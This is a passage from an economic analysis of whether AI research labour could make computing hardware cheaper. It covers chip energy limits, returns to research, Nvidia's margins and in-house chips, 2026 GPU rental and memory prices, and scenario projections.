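| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
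| Voltage | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which sets the lowest possible switching energy. A practical transistor needs 10 to 100 times that energy to work reliably. Ho and colleagues also assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers would require switching 30 to 3,000 transistors, depending on how much overhead designers could remove.

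They combined random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The estimate is very uncertain, and the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the remaining gains would last about 21 years from the H100. But AI labour would have to find many of those gains outside the industry's existing plans. The 2022 international roadmap for chips, which Ho and colleagues use for their cautious values, projects that the spacing of transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If wires shrank in proportion and the voltage fell to 0.6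 volts, the energy needed to charge them would fall by a factor of only 1.7.

The limit also shows why r can't stay as high as it has been. Energy efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years while research has grown by 6.8% a year, which implies an r of 3.8. If that held all the way to the limit, the remaining 7.7 doublings of efficiency would need only two doublings of cumulative research. A workforce ten times as large as today's could do that in under five years if there were no penalty for working in parallel. The last doublings before a physical limit are unlikely to be that easy, so r should fall well before the limit.

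Energy also limits how cheap compute can get, because even free chips would need power and a building. Those make up about 27% of a data centre's yearly cost, so free IT equipment would make each operation a little under four times cheaper. If the equipment also used 207 times less energy, the total reduction would be about 770-fold, or 21 years of progress at the baseline rate. The largest possible reduction is probably smaller, since no equipment is free and chips released since the H100 have already achieved some of the gain. Cheaper electricity or construction would increase it.

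This leaves room for a very large fall in costs, but less than the explosion model can produce. The earlier example in which AI does 20% of hardware research involves ten doublings of hardware quality, but conventional chips have fewer than eight doublings of energy efficiency left.

### What other technologies could change

Forethought gives a similar figure of about 100-fold for improvements within current chip technology, but this isn't independent evidence because it draws on Epoch AI's version of the work by Ho and colleagues. Forethought estimates a limit of about a millionfold for all technologies that erase information as they compute. At the baseline rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 15 years and a millionfold gain about 44. Most of the possible improvement would therefore require going beyond conventional chips.

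Ho and colleagues left several of the alternatives out of their estimate. Reversible computing is the most radical, because its circuits would recover most of the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat. Landauer's minimum energy applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible chip could in principle use less. Designers would have to change their circuits substantially, partly so that signals still arrive at the right time.

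Other approaches aim to reduce the energy used to move data. Fetching one 16-bit number from ordinary memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, roughly the energy of 530 arithmetic operations on numbers of that size. In-memory computing would do the arithmetic where the data are stored. Optical links would carry data as light instead of charging long wires. Groq and Cerebras already sell chips that depart from the usual arrangement by relying on fast memory on the chip itself.

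These savings matter more than the CMOS estimate suggests. Ho and colleagues modelled the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and treated them as typical, so their estimate leaves out most of the energy used to reach distant memory. A conventional chip that still fetched much of its data from outside would therefore stop improving well before the 207-fold limit.

A new technology might also restore high returns for a time. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it began to fall, which suggests that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. The same could happen when engineers start work on a new kind of chip. But many new technologies would need new materials, machines and factories. The historical r is an average over decades in which companies had time to build these, so it is weak evidence of how quickly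 AI labour could move the industry to a different technology.

### People and AI as researchers

AI systems might find the same remaining ideas at a different rate from people. One reason to expect higher returns is that copies of an AI system are all equally capable, so doubling their number doubles the supply of ability. By contrast, if companies hire the best people first, 18 times as many researchers provide less than 18 times as much ability.

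Bloom and colleagues partly allow for this, because less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to research spending. But as more people went to university, the average graduate may have become less able, which would mean that dividing spending by graduates' income exaggerates the growth in research effort. If measured effort were twice its true level by 2014, r would again be 6.7 instead of 5.1. Such a large error seems unlikely, because Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

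AI researchers may also have an advantage in learning time. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence from the economist Ben Jones that inventors now file their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, because there is more to learn before anyone can improve on existing knowledge. An AI system would have to learn the field only once, since every copy would have the same knowledge. If human learning time explains part of β, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise more slowly for AI than for humans.

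This advantage may be smaller in chipmaking than in other fields. Forethought notes that much of the relevant knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices, so AI developers can't easily collect it as training data. It is also harder to give an AI system automatic feedback when its work has to be tested with physical experiments.

Identical copies of an AI are likely to think of the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, so a million copies could duplicate far more work than a million people would. Good coordination, such as sharing all results immediately, could reduce the duplication.

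An r of 2 to 4 seems a better guide to the next several doublings than 5. Removing equipment from the historical figure gives about 3, and physical limits should lower it further as chips approach them. It could rise again if better chips allow developers to train more capable AI.

But r alone doesn't determine how fast hardware would improve. Research effort has grown by about 7% a year for decades, while AI could multiply it within a few years. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication could be worse if companies tried to double research in a single year than if they doubled it gradually. We can therefore estimate the ratio of λ to β from history, but not λ itself, and economists disagree about the value of λ.

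The table shows why this matters. It covers a case in which research effort rises tenfold at once and stays there, and progress is initially 37% a year. The figures leave out manufacturing delays and physical limits.

| λ | Improvement in five years if r = 5 | Improvement in five years if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200-fold | 79-fold |
| 0.5 | 57-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.25 | 14-fold | 11-fold |

Without AI, the baseline rate would give a 4.8-fold improvement over the same period. The top left figure exceeds the rough 770-fold ceiling for conventional chips, so reaching it would require a new technology. When λ is 0.25, lowering r from 5 to 2 makes little difference in the first five years, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way long before they run out of ideas. Over that period, hardware costs would depend more on how well thousands of AI researchers can divide the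 work than on the historical value of r.

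## Whether buyers would pay less for computing power

AI labour could make chips cheaper to produce without making them cheaper to buy, because the sellers might keep the saving. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% in each of the previous two quarters and 72.5% in mid-2025.

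How much of a saving reaches buyers depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. The table shows how the $930 that smaller dies and better yields might save on each B200 could affect the cost of compute, assuming the chip sells for $35,000 and chips make up 43% of that cost.

| How Nvidia responds to the saving | Fall in the chip's price | Fall in the cost of an hour of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps charging what buyers will pay in a shortage | 0% | 0% |
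| Passes on half of it | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Passes on all of it | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | 15% | 6% |

The second row is the textbook answer for a monopolist that loses the same number of sales for each dollar it adds to the price. The market in late 2026 looked more like the first row. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said demand exceeded supply. A seller in that position has no reason to cut prices when its costs fall.

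Nvidia's costs were in fact rising. It was absorbing the increase to honour existing orders and expected its margin to dip to between 71% and 72%. It planned new prices for its next fiscal year to bring the margin back to 72% or 73%. This suggests that Nvidia aims for a percentage margin, as in the last row. But a company that raises prices to protect its margin won't necessarily lower them to stop the margin from growing.

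Competition could lower prices much further. If rivals forced Nvidia's gross margin down from 75% to 50% and its production costs stayed the same, the price of its chips would halve and an hour of compute would be about 21% cheaper. Progress at the baseline rate would take nine months to lower the price that much, but only about two weeks to match the effect of passing on the full $930. AI labour might therefore reduce prices more by giving Nvidia's customers alternatives than by making Nvidia's chips cheaper to produce.

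### Designing a chip instead of buying one

Suppose a company saves a hypothetical $10,000 on every chip it designs for itself instead of buying from Nvidia. IBS estimates that a 5-nanometre chip costs $542 million to design, so the company would break even after 54,200 chips. If AI halved the design cost, it would break even after 27,100.

Even the larger number, 54,200 chips, is small for a leading AI company. OpenAI's system for its Jalapeño chip needs roughly 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, so 54,200 chips would use about 68 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power of a one-gigawatt site. The biggest buyers could afford to design chips before AI could help. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programmes, so money can't be the only obstacle. AI labour may help such companies more by supplying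 scarce skills and saving time than by saving money. The lower break-even point matters more to smaller companies.

Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño, OpenAI's in-house chip, produces almost as many tokens per dollar of total ownership cost as Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. They attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to the margin taken by Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, which is high but lower than Nvidia's.

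A tie on total cost suggests that the margin matters a great deal. Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt, so its owner spends less per token on electricity and buildings. If the total is the same, the chips must cost more per token than Rubin's, even with Broadcom's smaller margin. On these figures, Jalapeño seems to cost more to manufacture per token.

The comparison may overstate the cost of Jalapeño's tokens, however, because the Rubin figures include speculative decoding (using a small model to predict tokens for a larger one), which OpenAI hadn't yet added to Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues say this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, and they expect it to lower Jalapeño's costs too.

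There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño numbers. The Rubin numbers come from early results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026, and both systems have since improved or will improve. The tests also left out the largest open models, which are harder to get running on a new chip. OpenAI will receive most of its Jalapeño chips at the end of 2027, when Nvidia may be selling something better.

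Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip to other buyers because it needs every one it can get. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Anthropic is looking into one. These chips can lower prices for everyone else only indirectly, by reducing demand for Nvidia's products or giving large customers leverage in negotiations. An analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, and Kress largely avoided the question. Nvidia's margins over the past year give little sign that it has had to do so.

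Companies that design their own chips avoid paying Nvidia's margin, but they still face the industry's shortages and have to compete with Nvidia for memory. Jalapeño uses the same generation of high-bandwidth memory and the same 3-nanometre family of TSMC processes as Rubin. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to buying components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and it attributes most of the latest increase to multi-year memory deals.

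### Moving software between chips

Nvidia's power to charge high prices also depends on CUDA, the programming platform for its chips. Customers have spent years writing and tuning CUDA software, so a rival chip has to be cheap enough to make up for the cost of replacing that software. The kernels are often the hardest part to replace. If AI can write good kernels for any chip, customers can switch more easily and Nvidia loses some of its pricing power.

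OpenAI offers the best evidence that this is possible. Its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three open-weight models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, though none had been in the chip's production plan. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a memory-saving form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels of its own. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote these kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, and that throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. Within eight days, the team went from splitting a model across eight chips to splitting it across 32.

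Some of these kernels have about 3,000 lines of low-level code, which people would be slow to write. Still, Shan and colleagues' conclusion that Nvidia's software advantage is "potentially dead" seems premature. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program, and Codex had detailed measurements from the chip and a simulator that matched real hardware to within 5%. A customer moving to someone else's chip might have neither. The customer would also have to move the software that distributes requests, handles failures and monitors the machines. AI can also tune kernels for Nvidia's chips, which would raise the performance that rivals have to match.

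Easier switching would help even a buyer that never switches. If an AI company can show Nvidia that it could move its models to AMD's chips within two months, it has a stronger case for a discount. That case is weaker while AMD's chips are also hard to get.

### Getting more from the chips already installed

AI can also increase the useful work that existing chips do. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the system that later searched for cache policies in ArchAgent, describes several cases. In one, the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers idle capacity equal, on average, to 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. At a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.9 billion a year, 0.7% is worth about $62 million a year.

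AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve made another kernel, for attention, up to 32.5% faster. It made a more modest contribution to Google's TPU chips by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google included the change in a later TPU.

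The scheduling and kernel gains needed no new factory or chip, so they avoided most of the delays that hold back hardware. The kernels for Jalapeño are a more recent example of the same kind of work. Gains like these increase effective compute, the amount of useful work an owner gets from given hardware. They don't lower the price of a chip, because they don't change what it costs to make or how many the factories can produce.

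Software improvements can raise the price of chips. Suppose better software doubles the number of tokens each chip produces, and competition then halves the price of a token. If customers then use three times as many tokens, AI companies need 50% more chips than before and will bid up their price. If customers use only 50% more tokens, AI companies need a quarter fewer chips.

Both responses seem to have occurred in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes companies whose computing bills rose while the price per token fell, because their usage grew so quickly. But by December, total spending on AI had stalled, partly because usage was no longer growing fast enough to offset falling token prices, according to a TechCrunch report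 summarised in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. If that continues, further efficiency gains would reduce the demand for chips.

AI labour might also help companies buy compute on better terms, and the potential savings are large. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a small advisory firm, compared contracts of different lengths in its newsletter, *Adding It Up*.

| Length of contract | Yearly price per megawatt |
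|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| Cost of building the site, spread over five years | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |

A buyer that can commit for five years pays between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. If AI could forecast a company's needs more accurately, the company could make longer commitments with less risk. But a long contract is cheaper mainly because the buyer takes over the risk that prices will fall, so the discount doesn't make computing power cheaper to provide. World Journal reports that some AI companies now regret renting too much computing power and are trying to resell it.

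Better planning of sites and power supplies could save time as well as money. At the five-year prices in the table, a one-gigawatt data centre that opened a month early would earn an extra $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion. AI could help with forecasts, designs and permit applications, but not with the months of construction.

### What compute cost to rent in 2026

More capable AI raises what buyers are willing to pay for computing power. If a chip can do work worth $20 an hour, as in the example from 80,000 Hours, a company may willingly rent it for $7 even if it costs the owner only $3. So AI progress can raise the price of compute by increasing demand, even as it lowers the cost through research.

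GPUs normally become cheaper to rent as they age and better ones arrive, but in 2026 rents rose even for old models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the price tracker Ornn, found that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases of 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips, from the same source, and 9% for the six-year-old A100.

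Part of the discrepancy may come from a misreading. Asianet Newsable describes the range from 9% to 143% as the gap between actual rents and what rents would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. The starting point also matters, because rents for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23% in early 2026 before recovering.

Rent for the newer B300 was $4.55 per chip-hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The November rent was 58% higher than a year earlier. It was also more than twice the estimated $3.33 that a chip-hour costs the owner of an Nvidia rack at 80% use, though the index and that estimate may cover different systems.

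We can't tell from these figures exactly what a typical buyer pays. In mid-October, the H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Much of the market is also under private long-term contracts, which daily prices don't include.

Rents then fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* gives several of that report's figures. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* includes SemiAnalysis's own estimate, published on 4 December.

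| What the figure covers | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| B300, Liquid Compute's index | −7% | end of October to late November |
| B200 by the hour, Ornn | −8.8% | 8 to 24 November |
| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis | −10% | November |
| Two Blackwell chips for three to five years, according to one chief executive | up to −20% | against the October average |
| Some advanced chips on multi-year contracts, according to one executive | −30% to −40% | a few weeks |

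Individual executives reported the largest price falls, which may not be typical. Prices fell partly because the US government tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia that had expected Chinese customers suddenly offered their capacity to American ones. This was an unusual, one-time addition to supply, and it doesn't make compute cheaper to produce.

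Large buyers may not have seen prices fall at all. Elon Musk said prices were dropping for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs with ordinary networking, but rising significantly for large blocks with fast connections. Frontier AI developers need the large blocks for training. Musk's company SpaceX rents out such capacity and was also looking to rent more, so he knows the market but is not a neutral observer.

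### Memory prices

Memory has become much more expensive. DRAM is the ordinary working memory in computers, and manufacturers also stack DRAM chips to make HBM. When Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron devote more of their factories to HBM, they have less capacity for everything else. According to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, global DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from higher prices. The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

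Memory price increases have slowed since the middle of 2026. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and TrendForce expected another 20% in the fourth, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, these increases would roughly triple the price in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast fourth-quarter rises of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM alone and 15% to 20% for the NAND flash used in storage drives.

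One reason for the slowdown is that long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, according to udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. For 2027, TrendForce expects smaller increases each quarter, which would total 8% to 31% over the year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) also gives TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, less than Bernstein's forecast of $53 but well above the $15 that Epoch AI assumed for the B200's older memory.

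At TrendForce's prices, the 288 gigabytes of memory on one Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. At $15 per gigabyte, the same memory would have cost about $4,300. The increase is three to nine times the $930 that AI-assisted design and manufacturing might save on a B200.

Memory could soon take up most of cloud companies' capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the largest companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. These figures imply that spending on memory will more than double and spending on everything else will fall by about 9%. That fall is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast that its revenue will grow by about 75% in roughly the same period, although some of that revenue pays for the memory in Nvidia's systems.

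The shortage makes it more valuable to design chips that need less memory. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more GPUs, though each gigabit would cost 10% to 20% more. AI labour could help software run well with less memory. If memory limits production, using 10% less per GPU would let Nvidia make 11% more GPUs.

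### Electric power

Electricity can be the limit for companies that already have money and chips. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than budget or floor space, which is why it designed Jalapeño to produce as many tokens as possible per watt. Nvidia said at the same conference that data centres are limited by power. A company can order more GPUs much faster than it can get a larger grid connection, more cooling and backup generators. Some companies therefore generate electricity on site. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre relies heavily on this because its grid connection supplies far less power than it needs.

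When a site's power supply is fixed, more efficient chips are worth more than cheaper ones. Take a one-gigawatt site that earns between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion a year, in line with the five-year contracts above. Halving the price of its AI chips would save $1.9 billion a year. Chips that did 25% more work per watt, the improvement in Jalapeño's second version, would bring in another $2.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year if the extra output sold at the same rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that it makes no sense to choose a worse design because the chips cost less. Nvidia has an interest in that argument, but these figures support it as long as power is scarce.

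OpenAI and Nvidia both promote efficient chips, so their statements alone don't prove that power is the main constraint, but other evidence fits the claim. Musk asked for GB300 systems that were already online and ruled out hardware that would be ready later, which suggests that working, powered sites are harder to find than chips. Unsold servers could also mean that buyers have nowhere to plug them in, although weak demand would leave servers unsold too.

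Nvidia says it could sell more chips than its suppliers allow it to make, so power can't be the only limit. A shortage of memory seems to limit how many AI chips the industry can produce, and each company can run only as many as it has power for. AI labour can ease both shortages by making chips and software more efficient, but adding power plants and grid connections still requires construction.

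### A shortage in numbers

Rising demand can push up the price of compute even as costs fall. Suppose more capable AI raises the amount of compute buyers want at the current price by 60%, while new factories and data centres raise supply by 20%. The price then has to rise until supply and demand match.

How far it rises depends on two elasticities. If the elasticity of demand is 1, each 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by 1%. If the elasticity of supply is 0.5, each 1% rise brings out another 0.5%, for example because owners keep old chips running for longer. With p as the percentage change in price, a linear approximation gives:

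60 − 1 × p = 20 + 0.5 × p

p = (60 − 20) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 27

The price rises by about 27% and the quantity by about 33%. The approximation is rough for changes this large. Keeping the elasticities constant along the whole curve instead gives a price rise of 21%. With those elasticities, the 58% increase in B300 rents would mean demand had outgrown supply by a factor of about two.

When the price is 27% higher, a fixed budget buys 21% less compute, which cancels about nine months of progress at the baseline rate. Only the growth in supply varies in the table.

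| Growth in supply at the old price | Change in price | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +27% | +33% |
| 25% | +23% | +37% |
| 60% | 0% | +60% |
| 80% | −13% | +73% |

In the second row, the extra 5 percentage points might come from better yields or from chips that need less memory. They make compute about 3% cheaper than in the first row. During a shortage, AI labour therefore helps buyers when it lets existing factories produce more. A cheaper production step that adds no output only increases the seller's profit.

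The last two rows show what happens when new capacity arrives. This could take a while, because a large data centre takes about two years to build and memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028. Once supply has caught up with demand, owners have to compete for customers, and rents move towards the cost of providing compute. Savings from AI-assisted design and manufacturing would then be more likely to reach buyers. But if AI keeps improving, demand may rise again before that happens.

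Builders could also overestimate demand. Installed chips are worth running as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs, and electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a site, so in a glut rents could fall far below the full cost of compute. Buyers would pay very low prices for a time, but owners would order fewer new chips, and chip companies would have less money for research.

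## How far a given investment of AI labour would move the cost curve

Shortages and gluts can hide a change in production costs for years, so the projections here hold sellers' margins constant. They start from the ideas production function, in which the growth rate of hardware quality (H) is proportional to L^λ / H^β.

Suppose research effort (L) jumps to ten times its old path and stays there. If chip companies would have expanded research by 7% a year anyway, effort still grows by 7% a year, but from a base ten times as high. Hardware improves faster than before until ideas have become hard enough to find to absorb the extra effort. That happens when H^β reaches 10^λ times its old path, so the final gain in hardware quality is:

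10^(λ/β) = 10^r

The gain is about 3 times if r is 0.5, 10 times if r is 1 and 100,000 times if r is 5. In each case it's a level shift, because hardware eventually goes back to improving at its old rate.

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for AI software that also describes the path hardware would take. With g for growth rates, it reads:

d(ln g_H)/dt = λ·g_L − β·g_H

On the old path the two terms on the right are equal, so growth is steady. The jump in research effort briefly makes the first term very large, which raises g_H. Research effort then grows at its normal rate again, but hardware is still improving unusually fast, so the second term is larger than the first and growth slows until the terms are equal again. If λ is 0.5, growth in price-performance jumps from 37% to 171% a year and then declines. The table shows the gain over the old path.

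| Returns to research (r) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.1 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 4.7 times | 7.4 times | 9.4 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 8.4 times | 23 times | 54 times | 100 times |
| 5 | 15 times | 99 times | 1,100 times | 100,000 times |

The 100,000-fold gain is hard to believe. Even half of it would take about 74 years, and the old trend would have to continue throughout, which alone would improve hardware more than ten-billion-fold. Conventional chips probably have less than a thousandfold improvement left.

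The figure also does little more than restate Moore's law. At the historical growth rate of 6.8% a year, research effort takes 34 years to grow tenfold, and over 34 years the number of transistors on a chip rose more than 100,000-fold. Setting r to 5 assumes that research caused all of that progress.

### From AI labour to the cost of compute

AI labour would have to grow far more than tenfold to raise research effort tenfold. In the earlier example, where AI can do 20% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises effort only about fourfold (1,000^0.2), which would eventually make hardware 4 times better if r is 1 and about 1,000 times better if r is 5. If people and AI can't easily replace each other (an elasticity of 0.5), the same increase in AI labour raises effort only 1.25-fold.

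Better designs and processes also take time to reach customers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The scenarios below use a two-year delay.

AI research might also do nothing for part of the cost. For example, a chip that is only cheaper to buy saves nothing on buildings or electricity. The scenarios assume that 20% of the cost per operation gets no help from AI and keeps falling at the old rate. There is no good estimate of this share. If u is the share out of reach and G is the gain in hardware now in use, then:

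cost compared with the old path = u + (1 − u)/G

### Three scenarios over ten years

All three scenarios assume an r of 3, a λ of 0.5 and a sudden thousandfold increase in AI labour that can do 20% of hardware research. They ignore physical limits and differ only in what happens to research effort:

- **Bottleneck:** people and AI can't easily replace each other, so effort is 1.25 times its old path.
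- **Step:** effort is four times its old path. After the initial jump, AI labour grows only as fast as the human research workforce.
- **Loop:** effort also starts at four times its old path, but AI labour then grows in line with the quality of the chips in use, because the same budget can run more of it.

| | Old path | Bottleneck | Step | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort after ten years, compared with the old path | 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 9.6 |
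| Cost of compute now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost after 2 years | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Cost after 5 years | 20.7 | 19.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Cost after 10 years | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Yearly hardware improvement once the first gains arrive | 37% | 42% | 87% | 87% |
| Yearly hardware improvement after ten years | 37% | 40% | 60% | 83% |
| Yearly hardware improvement in the long run | 37% | 37% | 37% | 88% |

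After ten years, costs are about seven months ahead of the old path in the Bottleneck scenario, about three and a half years ahead in Step, and about four years ahead in Loop.

Only Loop changes the long-run slope of hardware progress, because its research effort keeps rising further above its old path, whereas in Step it makes a single gain. The old trend is growth of 31.5% a year with continuous compounding, and people doing 80% of the research supply 80% of that, or 25.2%. Through the extra AI labour, each 1% improvement in hardware eventually brings another 0.6% (0.2 × 3), which brings a further 0.36%, and so on. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … sums to 2.5, so growth settles at 2.5 × 25.2%, which is 63% a year with continuous compounding or 88% with annual compounding.

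Because of the delay, AI labour always runs on chips two years behind the latest research. This lowers the quality of the hardware at any given time, but not its long-run growth rate.

After ten years, compute costs 1.4 in Step and 1.2 in Loop, so cost alone would barely distinguish them. The yearly improvement would be more informative, since it is falling in Step and steady in Loop. Loop's slope change would also eventually turn back into a level shift, because AI can't affect part of the cost. If that part is 20%, compute can never cost less than a fifth of what it would have cost on the old path.

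The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Step scenario and shows the position after ten years.

| Change | Hardware gain over the old path | Compute cheaper than on the old path by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 times | 3.0 |
| r of 1 | 2.9 times | 2.1 |
| r of 5 | 7.4 times | 3.2 |
| λ of 0.25 | 2.5 times | 1.9 |
| λ of 1 | 20 times | 4.2 |
| No delay | 7.7 times | 3.3 |
| AI can do 40% of tasks | 68 times | 4.7 |
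| No cost out of reach | 5.8 times | 5.8 |

The share of research tasks that AI can automate matters most for hardware. Raising r from 3 to 5 again makes little difference in the early years. If AI could do 40% of tasks in Loop, hardware after ten years would be about 1,400 times better than on the old trend, and improvement would still be accelerating. The old trend itself contributes a 23-fold gain, so the total would be over 30,000-fold, far beyond what conventional chips allow.

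### The experience curve

All these projections assume that research makes hardware cheaper. A rival explanation is that costs fall because companies make more of a product. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of many technologies falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. With Q for cumulative production, the relationship known as Wright's law is:

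cost ∝ Q^(−w)

Each doubling of Q lowers cost by 1 − 2^(−w), which economists call the learning rate. A w of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies the law to space launches, distinguishes learning curves from experience curves. A learning curve describes how one product becomes cheaper as its makers standardise and scale up production. An experience curve covers a whole category of products, so it also includes the effects of new processes, changes in the market and jumps between generations. For launches, a 1% rise in the total payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram, a learning rate of about 21%.

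The standard learning rate for chips used to be 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to a comparison of average prices and total output from 1964 to 1975 that controlled for nothing else. They used better data, individual firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20%. DRAM is a useful case because memory is the largest production cost of an AI chip.

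Most of the learning took the form of higher yields. As many as 90% of the chips could be faulty early in a product's life, but with experience that share could fall below 10%. A firm learned three times as much from making another chip itself as from another firm making one. Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them.

Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found marginally significant carryover in only two of the seven generations. At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold rise in cumulative output cuts the cost of one generation by about half, but manufacturers then have to learn much of the next process afresh. This kind of learning therefore gives each generation its own one-time drop in cost.

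Wright's law nevertheless predicts costs well across industries. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on cost and production data for 62 technologies, using the data up to various past dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law made the best forecasts, ahead of a generalised Moore's law in which costs fall exponentially with time. But good forecasts don't prove that production causes costs to fall.

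### Why research and production are hard to separate

If production grows exponentially and costs fall exponentially, cost will follow Wright's law whatever makes costs fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) credits this observation to Sahal (1979) and finds that cumulative production usually follows a smooth exponential. Production growth would have to vary a lot for Wright's law to predict costs clearly better than Moore's law.

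The total computing power of AI chips sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and their price-performance has improved by about 37% a year. Dividing the logarithm of 1.37 by the logarithm of 2.5 gives a w of 0.34 and a learning rate of 21%, almost the same as Irwin and Klenow's 20% for DRAM. But the match is weak evidence about what lowered costs, since the DRAM figure describes learning within a generation and the figure for AI chips comes mostly from moving between generations. The same two growth rates would appear if research alone had lowered costs and buyers had responded by ordering more chips.

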